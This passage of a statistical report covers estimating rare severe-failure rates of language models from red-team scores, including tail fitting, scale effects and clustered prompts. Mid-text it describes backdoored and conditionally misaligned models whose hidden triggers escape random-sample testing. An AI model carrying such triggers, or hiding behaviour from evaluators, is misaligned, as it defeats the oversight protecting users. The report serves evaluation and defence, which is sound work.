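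Zhou acknowledges several limits. The study covers one data set, four models and two scorers, and only one pair of models was similar enough to compare. The protocol has accepted a difference only on simulated data, never on real data. Zhou switched to logits and chose the 99th percentile after the first results, and concedes that similar choices could produce a spurious positive finding elsewhere. The 99th-percentile threshold also doesn't fully satisfy the protocol. It leaves 300 exceedances, below the minimum of 500, and the protocol requires a quantile level 0.02 higher, which would exceed 1.

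### The scale changes the forecast

Switching to logits does not change how many outputs fail. For any strictly increasing transformation $T$, an output scores at least $c$ exactly when its transformed score is at least $T(c)$:

$$P(Y \ge c) = P\bigl(T(Y) \ge T(c)\bigr)$$

Sample quantiles transform in the same way, so the choice of scale affects only estimates beyond the range of the data. It affects those because each extrapolation formula is based on a particular tail shape, and transforming the scores changes that shape.

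Suppose the 95th percentile of a toxicity score is 0.01, the 99th is 0.05, and a severe failure is a score of 0.9 or more. A power law through the two percentiles has $\xi = 1$ and gives a failure rate of 6 in 10,000. It also puts 5 in 10,000 outputs above 1, the maximum possible score. An exponential tail fitted to the logits of the same two percentiles gives a failure rate of 7 in 100,000, about an eighth of the power-law rate.

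Engineers have the same problem with ocean waves. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analysed North Sea wave heights and then the squares of those heights, which are proportional to the drag force on an offshore structure. They estimated a tail index of −0.12 for the heights, which implies an upper limit, and 0.11 for the squares, which implies no upper limit. The estimated 100-year wave was 14.66 metres from the heights and 16.27 metres from the squares once converted back to metres.

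In theory, raising scores to a power $\lambda$ multiplies a positive tail index by $\lambda$ and leaves a zero or negative one unchanged. Wadsworth and colleagues prove a general version of this result but note that it holds only in the limit. At the thresholds people use in practice, the transformation changes the estimated index for light tails too.

Whether a score is "heavy-tailed" therefore depends on its scale. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to 1. In this report's notation, such a tail is bounded and has a strongly negative $\xi$, which is almost the opposite of what "heavy-tailed" usually means.

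The best scale is the one on which the tail most closely follows the formula. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) gives an example with random circles, whose areas have an exponential tail. Fitting the areas and converting the result back to radii works better than fitting the radii directly. With red-team scores, nobody knows the right scale in advance, and the data can only support a choice of scale up to the highest score observed.

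### Grades from 1 to 5

The scale causes more trouble when a judge gives whole-number grades. If grades run from 1 to 5 and a 5 counts as a severe failure, the failure rate is the share of fives. No output can score higher than 5, however harmful it is, so there is no tail beyond the top grade. An evaluator can't use these grades to estimate the rate of failures much worse than the rubric's description of a 5.

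Estimating the share of fives from the lower grades isn't safe either, because the extrapolation depends on the distances between grades, and the grades only give an order. Suppose that of 10,000 outputs, 200 get a 3 or higher, 20 get a 4 and none gets a 5. A power law through those two shares has $\xi = 0.125$ and predicts a 5 for about 3 outputs in 10,000. If the top grade were called 10 instead of 5, with the same description in the rubric, the prediction would fall to about 1 in a million, although the judge and the outputs would be the same.

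Quantile regression also provides little information about the tail in this example. Every quantile level between 0.98 and 0.998 has the same quantile, a score of 3, so fitting more levels in that range reveals nothing more about the tail's shape. A developer would first need a finer score, perhaps the probability that the judge assigns to the top grade.

Even a continuous score can lose information near its maximum. Zhou quotes three Mistral-Nemo completions that Detoxify scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a fictional murder threat, a football fan's rant and a quarrel between passengers. These scores reflect the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, which is a poor measure of how much harm the text could do, even on the logit scale.

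### Reward models

More evidence about tails comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to predict what people would prefer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed why the tail of their errors matters. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an enormous reward under a small penalty while being no more useful than before. (Their definition of "heavy" covers any tail that falls more slowly than every exponential, so it includes the log-normal.)

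Kwa and colleagues then looked at the scores of two reward models. The smaller one, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave approximately normal scores to random sequences of tokens. Starling 7B's scores were also approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its scores for 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They judged the scores consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. They also note that a model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores always have a maximum. A heavy tail can therefore only be an approximation over some range.

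Later findings are mostly similar for ordinary prompts. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on such prompts. They had to create heavy tails to study them, for example by raising each score to the eighth power and keeping its sign, which leaves every ranking unchanged. But when they trained a model to find token sequences that exploit a reward model, the upper tail became heavier without a transformation. Attacks that optimise prompts against a grader might have a similar effect on red-team scores.

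Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for a sign of heavy-tailed errors that doesn't depend on the scale. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, the very highest scores mostly reflect error, and the answers with those scores are no better than average. Across 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of scores contained fewer correct answers than average in only six, all of them in code generation. Normal errors that are larger for bad answers can produce the same pattern, so these six cases don't prove that the errors are heavy-tailed. Heavy tails are also possible in the other 59, since each prompt had only 32 answers. In simulations with up to 512 answers, Gui and colleagues saw no decline in the quality of the top-scoring answers for one error distribution that is technically heavy-tailed, with $\xi = 1/30$.

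On this evidence, a developer shouldn't assume a power law for red-team scores. Light tails are more common in the scores people have examined, but few of those scores came from attacks.

### Fitting lighter tails

For a score that is a probability, the logit scale is a sensible starting point, as long as the critical level is transformed too (0.9 becomes 2.2). For positive scores with no ceiling, Wadsworth and colleagues replace each score $y$ with $(y^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the original scale, apart from a shift, and it approaches the logarithm as $\lambda$ goes to zero. They estimate $\lambda$ together with the tail parameters, so the final intervals include uncertainty about the scale.

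Another option is a formula designed for light tails. He, Wang and Tong (2020), in *Extremal Linear Quantile Regression with Weibull-Type Tails*, study distributions whose exceedance probability falls roughly like $\exp(-y^{1/\theta})$, up to a change of units. The parameter $\theta$ is 0.5 for a normal distribution and 1 for an exponential one, and the tail index $\xi$ is zero for all of them. Their extrapolation, and the failure rate that follows from it, are

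$$Q(\tau^*) = Q(\tau)\left(\frac{\log(1-\tau^*)}{\log(1-\tau)}\right)^{\theta}, \qquad \hat p = (1-\tau)^{\,(c/Q(\tau))^{1/\theta}}$$

If the formula holds, plotting $\log Q(\tau)$ against $\log(-\log(1-\tau))$ gives a straight line with slope $\theta$. In simulations with 1,000 observations, He and colleagues estimated roughly the 99.9th percentile. One version of their method had a smaller error than ordinary quantile regression, by 19% when the noise was normal and by 37% for the noise with the slowest-decaying tails they tried.

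They also applied it to the birth weights of 31,912 babies. Ordinary quantile regression put the 99.99th percentile for girls with average characteristics at 5,675 grams. This was higher than the estimate for boys, mainly because one girl weighed 6,776 grams. Her weight had less effect on the extrapolated estimates.

With the percentiles of 2 and 4.47 from the running example, $\theta$ is 1.87 and the failure rate at 100 is about 3 in 100 billion, far below even the log-normal's 4 in 10 million. Like the power law, this formula depends on where zero is on the scale. It also doesn't work directly on logits, because the logit of any probability below 0.5 is negative.

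The generalized Pareto form avoids both problems, and a developer can fit it to logits or to the logarithms of scores. On the log scale, $\xi = 0$ corresponds to a power law in the original scores, and a negative $\xi$ corresponds to a lighter tail. The fit can still be badly wrong when extrapolated far beyond the data. For normally distributed scores, the earlier three-level fit implied a maximum 4.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores in the running example are log-normal, their logs are normal and the critical level is 4.96 standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds the implied maximum, so the estimated failure rate is exactly zero.

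Whichever form they use, developers can check it with a threshold-stability plot, which shows the estimate of $\xi$ and its interval at many thresholds. Zhou recommends publishing the whole plot instead of a single estimate. It would also help to plot the estimated failure rate and to judge any drift against its standard error, since a fixed limit such as 0.05 doesn't account for the number of exceedances.

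If the scores in the running example were log-normal, Hill's estimate of $\xi$ would fall from about 0.49 with the top 500 scores to 0.40 with the top 100, a change with a standard error of about 0.04. The estimated failure rate would fall from 18 to 4 in a million. The decline in the plot would correctly indicate that the power law overestimates the rate, but even the lower estimate is about twelve times the true rate.

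## When do ordinary bad scores say nothing about severe failures?

Threshold plots and goodness-of-fit tests check only the part of the curve that has data. Extrapolation also requires the same model to hold from there to the critical level, and a model can fit well at one quantile level but poorly slightly above it.

Wang and Wang, for example, tested whether rainfall records share a common slope. They found no evidence against equal slopes at quantile levels from 0.990 to 0.995 (p = 0.794), but decisively rejected equal slopes when they included levels up to 0.998. Someone whose shorter record forced them to stop at 0.995 would have had no reason to doubt the common slope.

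### The common-slope test

The usual test starts from separate quantile regressions at $K$ levels. It collects the differences between their slopes in a vector $d$ and compares them with the differences that chance alone would produce:

$$W = d^\top \hat V^{-1} d$$

Here $\hat V$ is the estimated covariance matrix of $d$. With $q$ features and equal true slopes, $W$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(K-1)q$ degrees of freedom, so a large $W$ is evidence against a common slope. R Documentation's *Anova function for quantile regression fits* describes an implementation based on a 1982 test by Koenker and Bassett.

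In a safety evaluation, this test could easily miss an important difference. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs come from role-play prompts. Scores on ordinary prompts follow the power law from the running example, with a 95th percentile of 2 and a 99th of 4.47. Role play has the same 95th percentile, but its 99th is one point higher, at 5.47. Extending a power law through each pair of percentiles gives a failure rate of 2 in 100,000 for ordinary prompts and about 10 in 100,000 for role play. But the estimated change in the role-play effect from the 95th to the 99th percentile has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the test would miss the difference about nine times in ten.

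The p-value also assumes that the estimated slopes are approximately normally distributed, which requires enough observations in the tail. For continuous features, Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 observations above the estimated quantile for each coefficient. For a yes-or-no feature, only observations with the feature count. In this example, only about 5 role-play outputs lie above their 99th percentile, and reaching 15 would take 30,000 outputs in total.

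The rainfall records have about 12 observations per coefficient at 0.995 and 5 at 0.998. In heavy-tailed simulations, *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) found that confidence intervals based on the normal distribution were much too narrow at extreme levels. A test with the same flaw would reject equal slopes too often, so the rejection at 0.998 may be weaker evidence against equal slopes than it appears.

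The ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve this problem because it is not consistent for extreme quantiles. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe an alternative that refits the regression on many small subsamples, at a lower quantile level that keeps the expected number of exceedances the same. To study the 0.999 level with 10,000 outputs, an evaluator could fit the 0.933 level on subsamples of 150, since both give 10 expected exceedances. They advise computing both kinds of interval and treating a large disagreement as a warning.

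### What a wrong model converges to

Quantile index regression doesn't need equal slopes, but it does need one formula to hold for the whole upper curve. Zhang and colleagues show what happens when the formula is wrong. With unlimited data, the fitted parameters $\beta_0$ satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^K E\left[\Bigl\{F\bigl(Q(\tau_k,\theta(X,\beta_0)) \mid X\bigr) - \tau_k\Bigr\}\,\frac{\partial Q(\tau_k,\theta(X,\beta_0))}{\partial \beta}\right] = 0$$

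The part in curly brackets is the share of outputs that score below the fitted surface, minus the share that should. The fit balances these errors across the $K$ chosen levels.

The equation shows why extrapolating from such a fit "has no guarantee", as Zhang and colleagues put it. It depends on the true distribution $F$ only through the share of outputs below each fitted surface. If every output above the highest surface became a hundred times worse, these shares would not change, and the same parameters would still satisfy the equation. If the highest quantile level is 0.99, the true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 1% without affecting the fit.

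Following their advice to place the levels near the target reduces precision. In the running example, raising the lowest level from 0.95 to 0.99 shortens the extrapolation from a 2,500-fold drop in probability to a 500-fold drop, but it also cuts the exceedances from 500 to 100. By the earlier standard-error formula, this widens the 95% interval for the failure rate from a factor of 2 in each direction to a factor of 3.4.

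The loss of data also makes it harder to identify which features matter. In a simulation with 50 candidate features and about 350 observations, Zhang and colleagues' method selected exactly the right features in 92% of runs when the quantile levels started at the median, but in 48% when they started at the 90th percentile. With about 1,760 observations, the figures were 100% and 96%.

### A hidden trigger

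The formula can also be wrong for severe outputs, even when it is right for ordinary ones, because the severe ones have a separate cause. Suppose the scores in the running example still follow a power law, except that one prompt in 10,000 contains a hidden trigger that always makes the model's output score above 100. The true rate of severe failures rises from 2 to 12 in 100,000, or from 1,000 to 6,000 in 50 million outputs.

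The 99th percentile hardly moves. If $S(q)$ is the share of ordinary outputs that score above $q$, the new percentile solves

$$0.9999\,S(q) + 0.0001 = 0.01 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S(q) \approx 0.0099, \qquad q \approx 4.494$$

Without the trigger, the percentile was 4.472, so the trigger raises it by 0.5%, about a tenth of its standard error with 10,000 scores. Extrapolating from the new 95th and 99th percentiles gives a failure rate of 2.1 in 100,000, and the 95% interval still runs from roughly 1 to 4 in 100,000. Adding quantile levels between the 95th and 99th percentiles would not help, because the trigger barely changes any of them.

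Counting severe failures works better here. The sample has a 30% chance of containing none, in which case the zero-failure bound is 30 in 100,000, which is loose but still above the true rate. If the sample does contain a severe failure, the developer has only weak evidence against the power law, because a sample this large would contain at least one 18% of the time without the trigger, compared with 70% when the trigger is present.

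A trigger would have to cause severe failures in about 17 of the 10,000 sampled outputs to raise the 99th percentile by two standard errors. With that many failures in the sample, the developer could count them directly.

Researchers have produced models that behave somewhat like this. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of recipes. In 20% of them, all for fish dishes, one ingredient was poisonous. None of the model's answers were misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% were when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. When they asked about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none for the same question about a road trip.

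Rates were higher with insecure code. The models were trained on a mix of 20% insecure code examples and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Without that system prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data.

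If one user prompt in 1,000 contained a cue like the maritime one and 5% of the answers to such prompts were misaligned, the overall rate would be 5 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about ten with the cue and would probably produce no misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, but point out that developers normally mix any bad training data with much more good data, as in the experiments.

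### One tail index for every prompt

Different kinds of prompt can also have different tails, which a composite fit with a common slope can't represent. If role play adds the same number of points at every quantile, it doesn't change how fast the tail decays. If the fit uses log scores, a common slope multiplies all scores by a constant, which doesn't change the tail index either.

Letting the slopes vary between quantile levels doesn't always remove this restriction. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) considers heavy-tailed outcomes whose upper quantiles are linear in features that range from 0 to 1. It proves that, under a mild condition on the coefficients, the tail index is the same for all feature values.

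To see why, let $x$ be the share of a prompt's text that is role play. Linearity means that

$$Q(\tau \mid x) = (1-x)\,Q(\tau \mid 0) + x\,Q(\tau \mid 1)$$

Suppose $Q(\tau \mid 0)$ grows like $(1-\tau)^{-0.25}$ and $Q(\tau \mid 1)$ like $(1-\tau)^{-0.5}$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the second term outgrows the first, so every prompt with any role play has a tail index of 0.5. Only prompts with no role play can have a lighter tail. A yes-or-no feature has no values in between, so separate regressions at each quantile level can give each type of prompt its own index, while composite regression with a common slope gives both types the same index.

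The restriction can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary, with $\xi = 0.25$, and 10% are role play, with $\xi = 0.5$. Scores for both types have a 95th percentile of 2 and follow a power law above it.

| Score above | Ordinary, per million outputs | Role play, per million outputs | Share from role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 1,150 | 800 | 41% |
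| 10 | 72 | 200 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 2 | 99.6% |

The true failure rate at a critical level of 100 is 2 in a million, nearly all of it from role play. But with 500 exceedances, about 450 come from ordinary prompts, and Hill's estimate for the pooled scores is about 0.275. This gives an extrapolated failure rate of 3 in 100 million, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 12 in 100 million. The estimate is about 60 times too low.

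The checks from the previous section would probably not reveal the problem. The standard deviation of the log exceedances is 1.07 times their mean, about one and a half standard errors above the ratio of 1 expected under a power law. Using the top 100 scores instead of the top 500 raises the estimate of $\xi$ to 0.30, a change of less than one standard error.

### Are severe failures the far end of ordinary ones?

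A defender of extrapolation could reply that hidden triggers are unusual and that severe failures are usually more extreme versions of common ones. This seems plausible for some harms. For example, the same weakness in a model's refusals may produce either a slightly too detailed answer about a toxic chemical or a dangerously detailed one, depending on the prompt and on chance.

Jones and colleagues' results give this view some support. Most of their forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten, and they would have been much worse if the most dangerous prompts had nothing in common with the merely bad ones. However, each forecast in their main test concerned a single substance and a single harmful sentence, so the prompts were more alike than in a typical deployment.

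Some triggers are gradual. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to produce sexist content when the user's prompt is openly racist. The more racist the prompt, the more likely the model is to produce sexist content, though a mild or passing remark is usually not enough. An evaluator who scored prompts for racism could fit this relationship and perhaps predict how the model would respond to worse prompts. Severity scores for the outputs would be less useful, because the probability of sexist content rises gradually rather than its severity.

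The training for these hidden behaviours also included prompts close to the trigger, paired with ordinary helpful answers. If this works as intended, the model's answers to prompts that almost meet the condition show no sign of the hidden behaviour. Some of the behaviours require several conditions at once, so an evaluator who tests the conditions one at a time could find nothing wrong.

In Dubiński and colleagues' results, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, so a relatively narrow fault and a much worse one can have a common cause. Moderately bad behaviour is therefore a reason to look for severe failures, but it doesn't determine their rate. When both kinds of behaviour depend on the same cue, a test without the cue will miss both. The average rate of misaligned answers to coding-style prompts rose steadily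 with the share of insecure code in the training data, but for some individual questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

So the reply is reasonable for failures that differ mainly in degree, but it may not cover every severe failure. To check, a developer could take a severe failure from an earlier model or a real incident and sample many more answers to the same prompt and slight variations of it. If the scores fall along a continuous range, the failure is probably an extreme form of a common one. If nearly all the answers are either harmless or severe, the failure probably has a separate cause, and the extrapolated rate shouldn't include it.

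### Partial remedies

Different tail indices are the easiest of these problems to address if the evaluator knows which types of prompt to compare. In *Testing Tail-Index Homogeneity via Exceedance-Covariate Independence*, Yang (2026) proposes a test that uses the log exceedances that Hill's estimator averages, but doesn't require estimating the indices. If all prompts have the same tail index, these logs have approximately the same distribution for every type of prompt, even if some types exceed the threshold far more often. The test measures how strongly the logs depend on the features, then randomly reassigns the logs among the outputs many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance.

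In the example with two types of prompt, the average log is 0.25 for ordinary prompts and 0.5 for role play. With 450 exceedances from ordinary prompts and 50 from role play, even a simple comparison of the averages would nearly always detect the difference that the pooled checks missed.

Raising the threshold can make such a difference harder to detect, because the heavier-tailed type makes up a growing share of the remaining scores. Yang therefore also offers a version that uses a fifth of the data to divide prompts into likely heavier-tailed and lighter-tailed groups, then keeps an equal number of top scores from each. On French motor insurance claims, the tests did not reject a common index, though a driver's claims record and the vehicle's power were associated with larger high-end claims. Yang notes that failing to reject a common index does not establish that all drivers share one.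 *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) gives a related test of whether the extreme quantiles of separate groups are proportional to each other.

If the indices differ, the evaluator can fit each type separately and average the rates using the deployment mix, although this makes the estimates noisier. With only 50 exceedances for role play, the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about one-ninth of the estimate to about nine times it. But pooling underestimated the total by a factor of 60, so separate fits are better in this case. Wang, Cai and colleagues also fit groups separately in a study of American wages at age 30, and estimate a tail index of 0.25 for people with a college education and 0.15 for others. The estimated effect of college on hourly wages therefore grows with the quantile level, from $18 at the 99th percentile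 to $44 at the 99.9th.

With many features, there may be too few exceedances to fit a separate tail for every combination. Quantile index regression can let the tail index depend on the features, but it performs badly if the assumed form of this dependence is wrong. *Extremal Random Forests* (Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke, 2022) does not require choosing this form in advance. It uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to measure how similar observations are. For each prompt, the method would fit a generalized Pareto tail that gives more weight to exceedances from similar prompts. A penalty keeps the tail index from varying too much between prompts when data are scarce.

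None of these methods can detect a trigger that is missing from the data, so the evaluator has to look for separate causes directly. Dubiński and colleagues' approach of asking the same question with and without a suspected cue would be a good start. The evaluator could then add the contribution of each cue to the extrapolated rate for ordinary failures:

$$\hat p = \hat p_{\text{ordinary}} + \sum_j w_j r_j$$

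Here $w_j$ is the share of deployment prompts that contain cue $j$, and $r_j$ is the rate of severe failures among them. The formula assumes that the cues don't overlap and that $\hat p_{\text{ordinary}}$ excludes the failures they cause. We can estimate $w_j$ by searching real traffic, without grading any outputs. If a cue appears in one prompt in 1,000 and 300 test prompts with the cue produce no severe failures, the upper bound on $r_j$ is 1%, and the cue contributes at most 1 in 100,000 to the total. Getting the same bound from a random sample of all prompts would take 300,000 outputs.

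This only works for cues that someone thinks to test. Dubiński and colleagues knew what was in the training data and designed their cues to match it, which an outside evaluator usually can't do. Even a developer with full access might not guess the right cues. In some of the experiments, for example, the training examples included an instruction that presented the bad behaviour as acceptable. After this training, prompts with similar wording could trigger misaligned answers even when they meant the opposite.

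## What happens when prompts are variants of one another?

The standard errors so far have treated the 10,000 scores in the running example as independent, but red-team scores seldom are. As Kaur notes, benchmark authors write many prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so a weakness that affects one prompt in a family tends to affect the others. Several answers to the same prompt share its elicitation probability, and the turns of a conversation share everything that came before. The judge can add dependence too, since a judge that misreads one kind of answer will misgrade every output of that kind. Asking it again is only a partial cure: *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated verdicts by one language model on the same item as correlated. (Searching for high scores creates another kind of dependence,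 which the next section covers.)

When prompts are variants of one another, their outputs are correlated, but the usual variance formula assumes that they aren't. The formula does include a different correlation, the one between quantile levels, which arises because each output enters every check loss.

### The design effect

Clustering need not bias the estimated rate. If the templates are a fair sample of those that matter, the expected share of outputs above a threshold is the same with or without correlation. But the observed share will typically be further from its expected value. For the average of $m$ scores with variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$ between every pair,

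$$\text{Var} = \frac{m v + m(m-1)\rho v}{m^2} = \frac{v}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, a term from survey sampling. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

Suppose the 10,000 scores come from 200 templates with 50 variants each, and the within-template correlation in exceedances of the 95th percentile is 0.2. When one variant exceeds the threshold, any other variant of that template does so 24% of the time instead of 5%. The design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.2 = 10.8$, so the 500 exceedances carry about as much information as 46 independent ones. A shift of one standard error multiplies or divides the estimate of 20 in a million by about 3.2, compared with 1.4 if the scores were independent, and the 95% interval runs from 2 to 190 in a million. A developer who ignored the clustering would report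 an interval of 10 to 40 in a million, and intervals calculated that way would contain the true rate only about 45% of the time.

The table shows other ways to spend the same 10,000 outputs, with the correlation still at 0.2.

| Templates × variants | Design effect | Effective exceedances | One standard error multiplies the rate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 50 | 10.8 | 46 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 2.8 | 179 | 1.8 |
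| 2,000 × 5 | 1.8 | 278 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 × 1 | 1.0 | 500 | 1.4 |

Writing more variants of the same 200 templates would hardly help. The 10,000 outputs carry as much information as 926 independent ones, and an unlimited number of variants would only raise that number to 1,000.

The factor of 3.2 is approximate and could be too pessimistic. It applies one design effect to both the number of exceedances and the tail index $\xi$, but the error in $\xi$ depends on how far scores go above the threshold. If templates differ in how often their scores cross the threshold but not in how far above it they go, clustering doesn't make $\xi$ less certain, and the factor is only about 1.5. A developer can see which case is closer by checking whether the average log exceedance differs between templates by more than chance would explain.

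### How strong is the correlation in practice?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. Clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, which has a few. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which is closer to a red-team set made of variants because it consists of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

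Repeated answers to one prompt can be much more alike. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating every run as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. The same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary for estimating performance on those 99 problems, since the choice of problems adds no uncertainty there. A developer forecasting a deployment is predicting performance on new problems, because users will bring prompts that the test didn't include.

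Zhou and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature (a setting for how random a model's word choices are), and a higher temperature would probably reduce the correlation. Neither their figures nor Miller's measure how often variants exceed a high severity threshold together. The 0.2 in the example is therefore an assumption, and a developer should replace it with an estimate from the test.

Some evaluators already account for clustering. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do office work, found a correlation of 0.48 between trials of the same task in a pilot, so it resamples whole tasks for all its intervals, including those for the rate of unsafe actions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling at several levels, from scenarios down to individual attempts, and warns that resampling only the attempts dramatically understates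 uncertainty. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can compute clustered standard errors. But Kaur found that none of nine public disclosures by frontier developers reported the dependence between results. Developers could fix this at no cost by publishing either the correlation or the effective sample size.

### Resampling whole templates

With quantile regression and an extrapolation on top, the easiest way to get a standard error that allows for clustering is to resample templates instead of outputs:

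1. Draw 200 templates at random with replacement, and keep all 50 variants each time a template comes up.
2. Refit the composite quantile regression and repeat the whole extrapolation, including the estimate of $\xi$.
3. Record the logarithm of the estimated failure rate.
4. Do this about 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the recorded values is the standard error.

The resampling unit should be the largest group that the developer drew independently. If each variant also has five sampled answers, those answers should be resampled together with their template.

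Hagemann (2014), in *Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models*, gives the theory for ordinary quantile regression. Write $\psi_\tau(e) = \tau - \mathbf{1}\{e<0\}$ for the slope of the check loss and $e_{ik}$ for the residual of variant $k$ of template $i$ at level $\tau$ (with $e'_{il}$ the residual at level $\tau'$). For $G$ templates, the covariance that determines the standard errors is

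$$\Sigma(\tau,\tau') = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{k}\sum_{l} E\bigl[\psi_\tau(e_{ik})\,\psi_{\tau'}(e'_{il})\,x_{ik}x_{il}^\top\bigr]$$

The terms with $k \ne l$ are the effect of clustering. With one variant per template, there are no such terms, and the formula reduces to the usual $\min(\tau,\tau')-\tau\tau'$ times the average of $xx^\top$.

Hagemann's own method keeps all the data and draws a random weight for each cluster, with mean zero and variance one. It multiplies the cluster's contribution to the gradient of the loss by this weight, then refits the regression with one added artificial observation that carries the perturbation. A composite version would presumably sum each cluster's contributions over the quantile levels, using the same weight for that cluster at every level. Hagemann's proof covers a fixed range of levels strictly between 0 and 1, so it supports error bars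 at intermediate levels but not at extreme ones.

### Too few templates, or one that dominates

These methods need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 as the usual minimum and puts the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with up to 100 questions and found that neither ordinary nor clustered normal-theory confidence intervals had the right coverage. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution.

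Most of the 200 templates contribute little to the tail. If the templates' exceedance probabilities follow a beta distribution with the example's mean of 0.05 and correlation of 0.2, about 58% of templates have no exceedances, and the 20 templates with the most exceedances supply about 60% of the 500 exceedances.

The problem is worse if the templates differ in size, because one with several hundred variants might supply 300 of the 500 exceedances. A resample would miss that template 37% of the time, include it once 37% of the time and include it twice 18% of the time, so the estimated rates would cluster around a few values. Their spread would mostly reflect how often that template was drawn, and would give little information about how common such templates are among those nobody wrote.

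Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, prove a result of this kind for linear regression. The usual normal approximation holds only if the largest cluster's contribution is negligible, and when it isn't, resampling whole clusters fails too. In one of their examples, a nominal 5% test rejects a true hypothesis 25% of the time. They also tested the normal approximation for 31 papers in two leading economics journals and rejected it for 24.

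They offer two remedies. The first recomputes the test statistic on many small subsets of clusters and keeps the original estimate. The second gives large clusters less weight, which can change the quantity being estimated. Reducing their weight is risky here because the dominant template may be the main source of severe failures. It would be more natural to treat that template like a suspected cue, with its own failure rate and share of deployment prompts.

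### Pooling tail estimates that depend on each other

Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler take a different approach in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, estimating the tail from several samples and allowing for the dependence between them. To apply their method here, one can put the first variant of every template in one sample, the second in another, and so on. The samples are dependent because they share templates, which are independent of each other.

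Let $R$ be the chance that a second variant scores in the top share of its sample, given that the first variant does, in the limit as that share shrinks to zero. For $m$ samples of equal size, with equal weights and $k$ exceedances in total, their general result reduces to

$$\text{Var}(\hat\xi) \approx \frac{\xi^2}{k}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)R\bigr]$$

This is Hill's variance times a design effect, with $R$ in place of $\rho$. If $R = 0.2$, clustering affects $\xi$ as much as the example assumed. If $R = 0$, variants still exceed moderate thresholds together but not very high ones, and the usual formula for $\xi$ is right in large samples. A developer can estimate $R$ by counting how often two variants of a template are both among the top scores, then check whether this happens less often as the threshold rises.

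In simulations with two to five samples and substantial dependence, nominal 95% intervals from the ordinary Hill estimator contained the true value as little as 75% of the time. The theory has limits for red-team data because it assumes a fixed number of samples, each with many exceedances, while 50 samples of 200 scores have only about 10 each. With many independent samples and a bounded number of exceedances in each, the pooled $\hat\xi$ can still converge to the right value, but the pooled extreme quantile does not, because it is extrapolated from the individual samples' threshold scores, which stay biased however many samples there are. It would therefore be safer to estimate one threshold from all the scores and use the grouping only for the error bars.

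### Failures that arrive together

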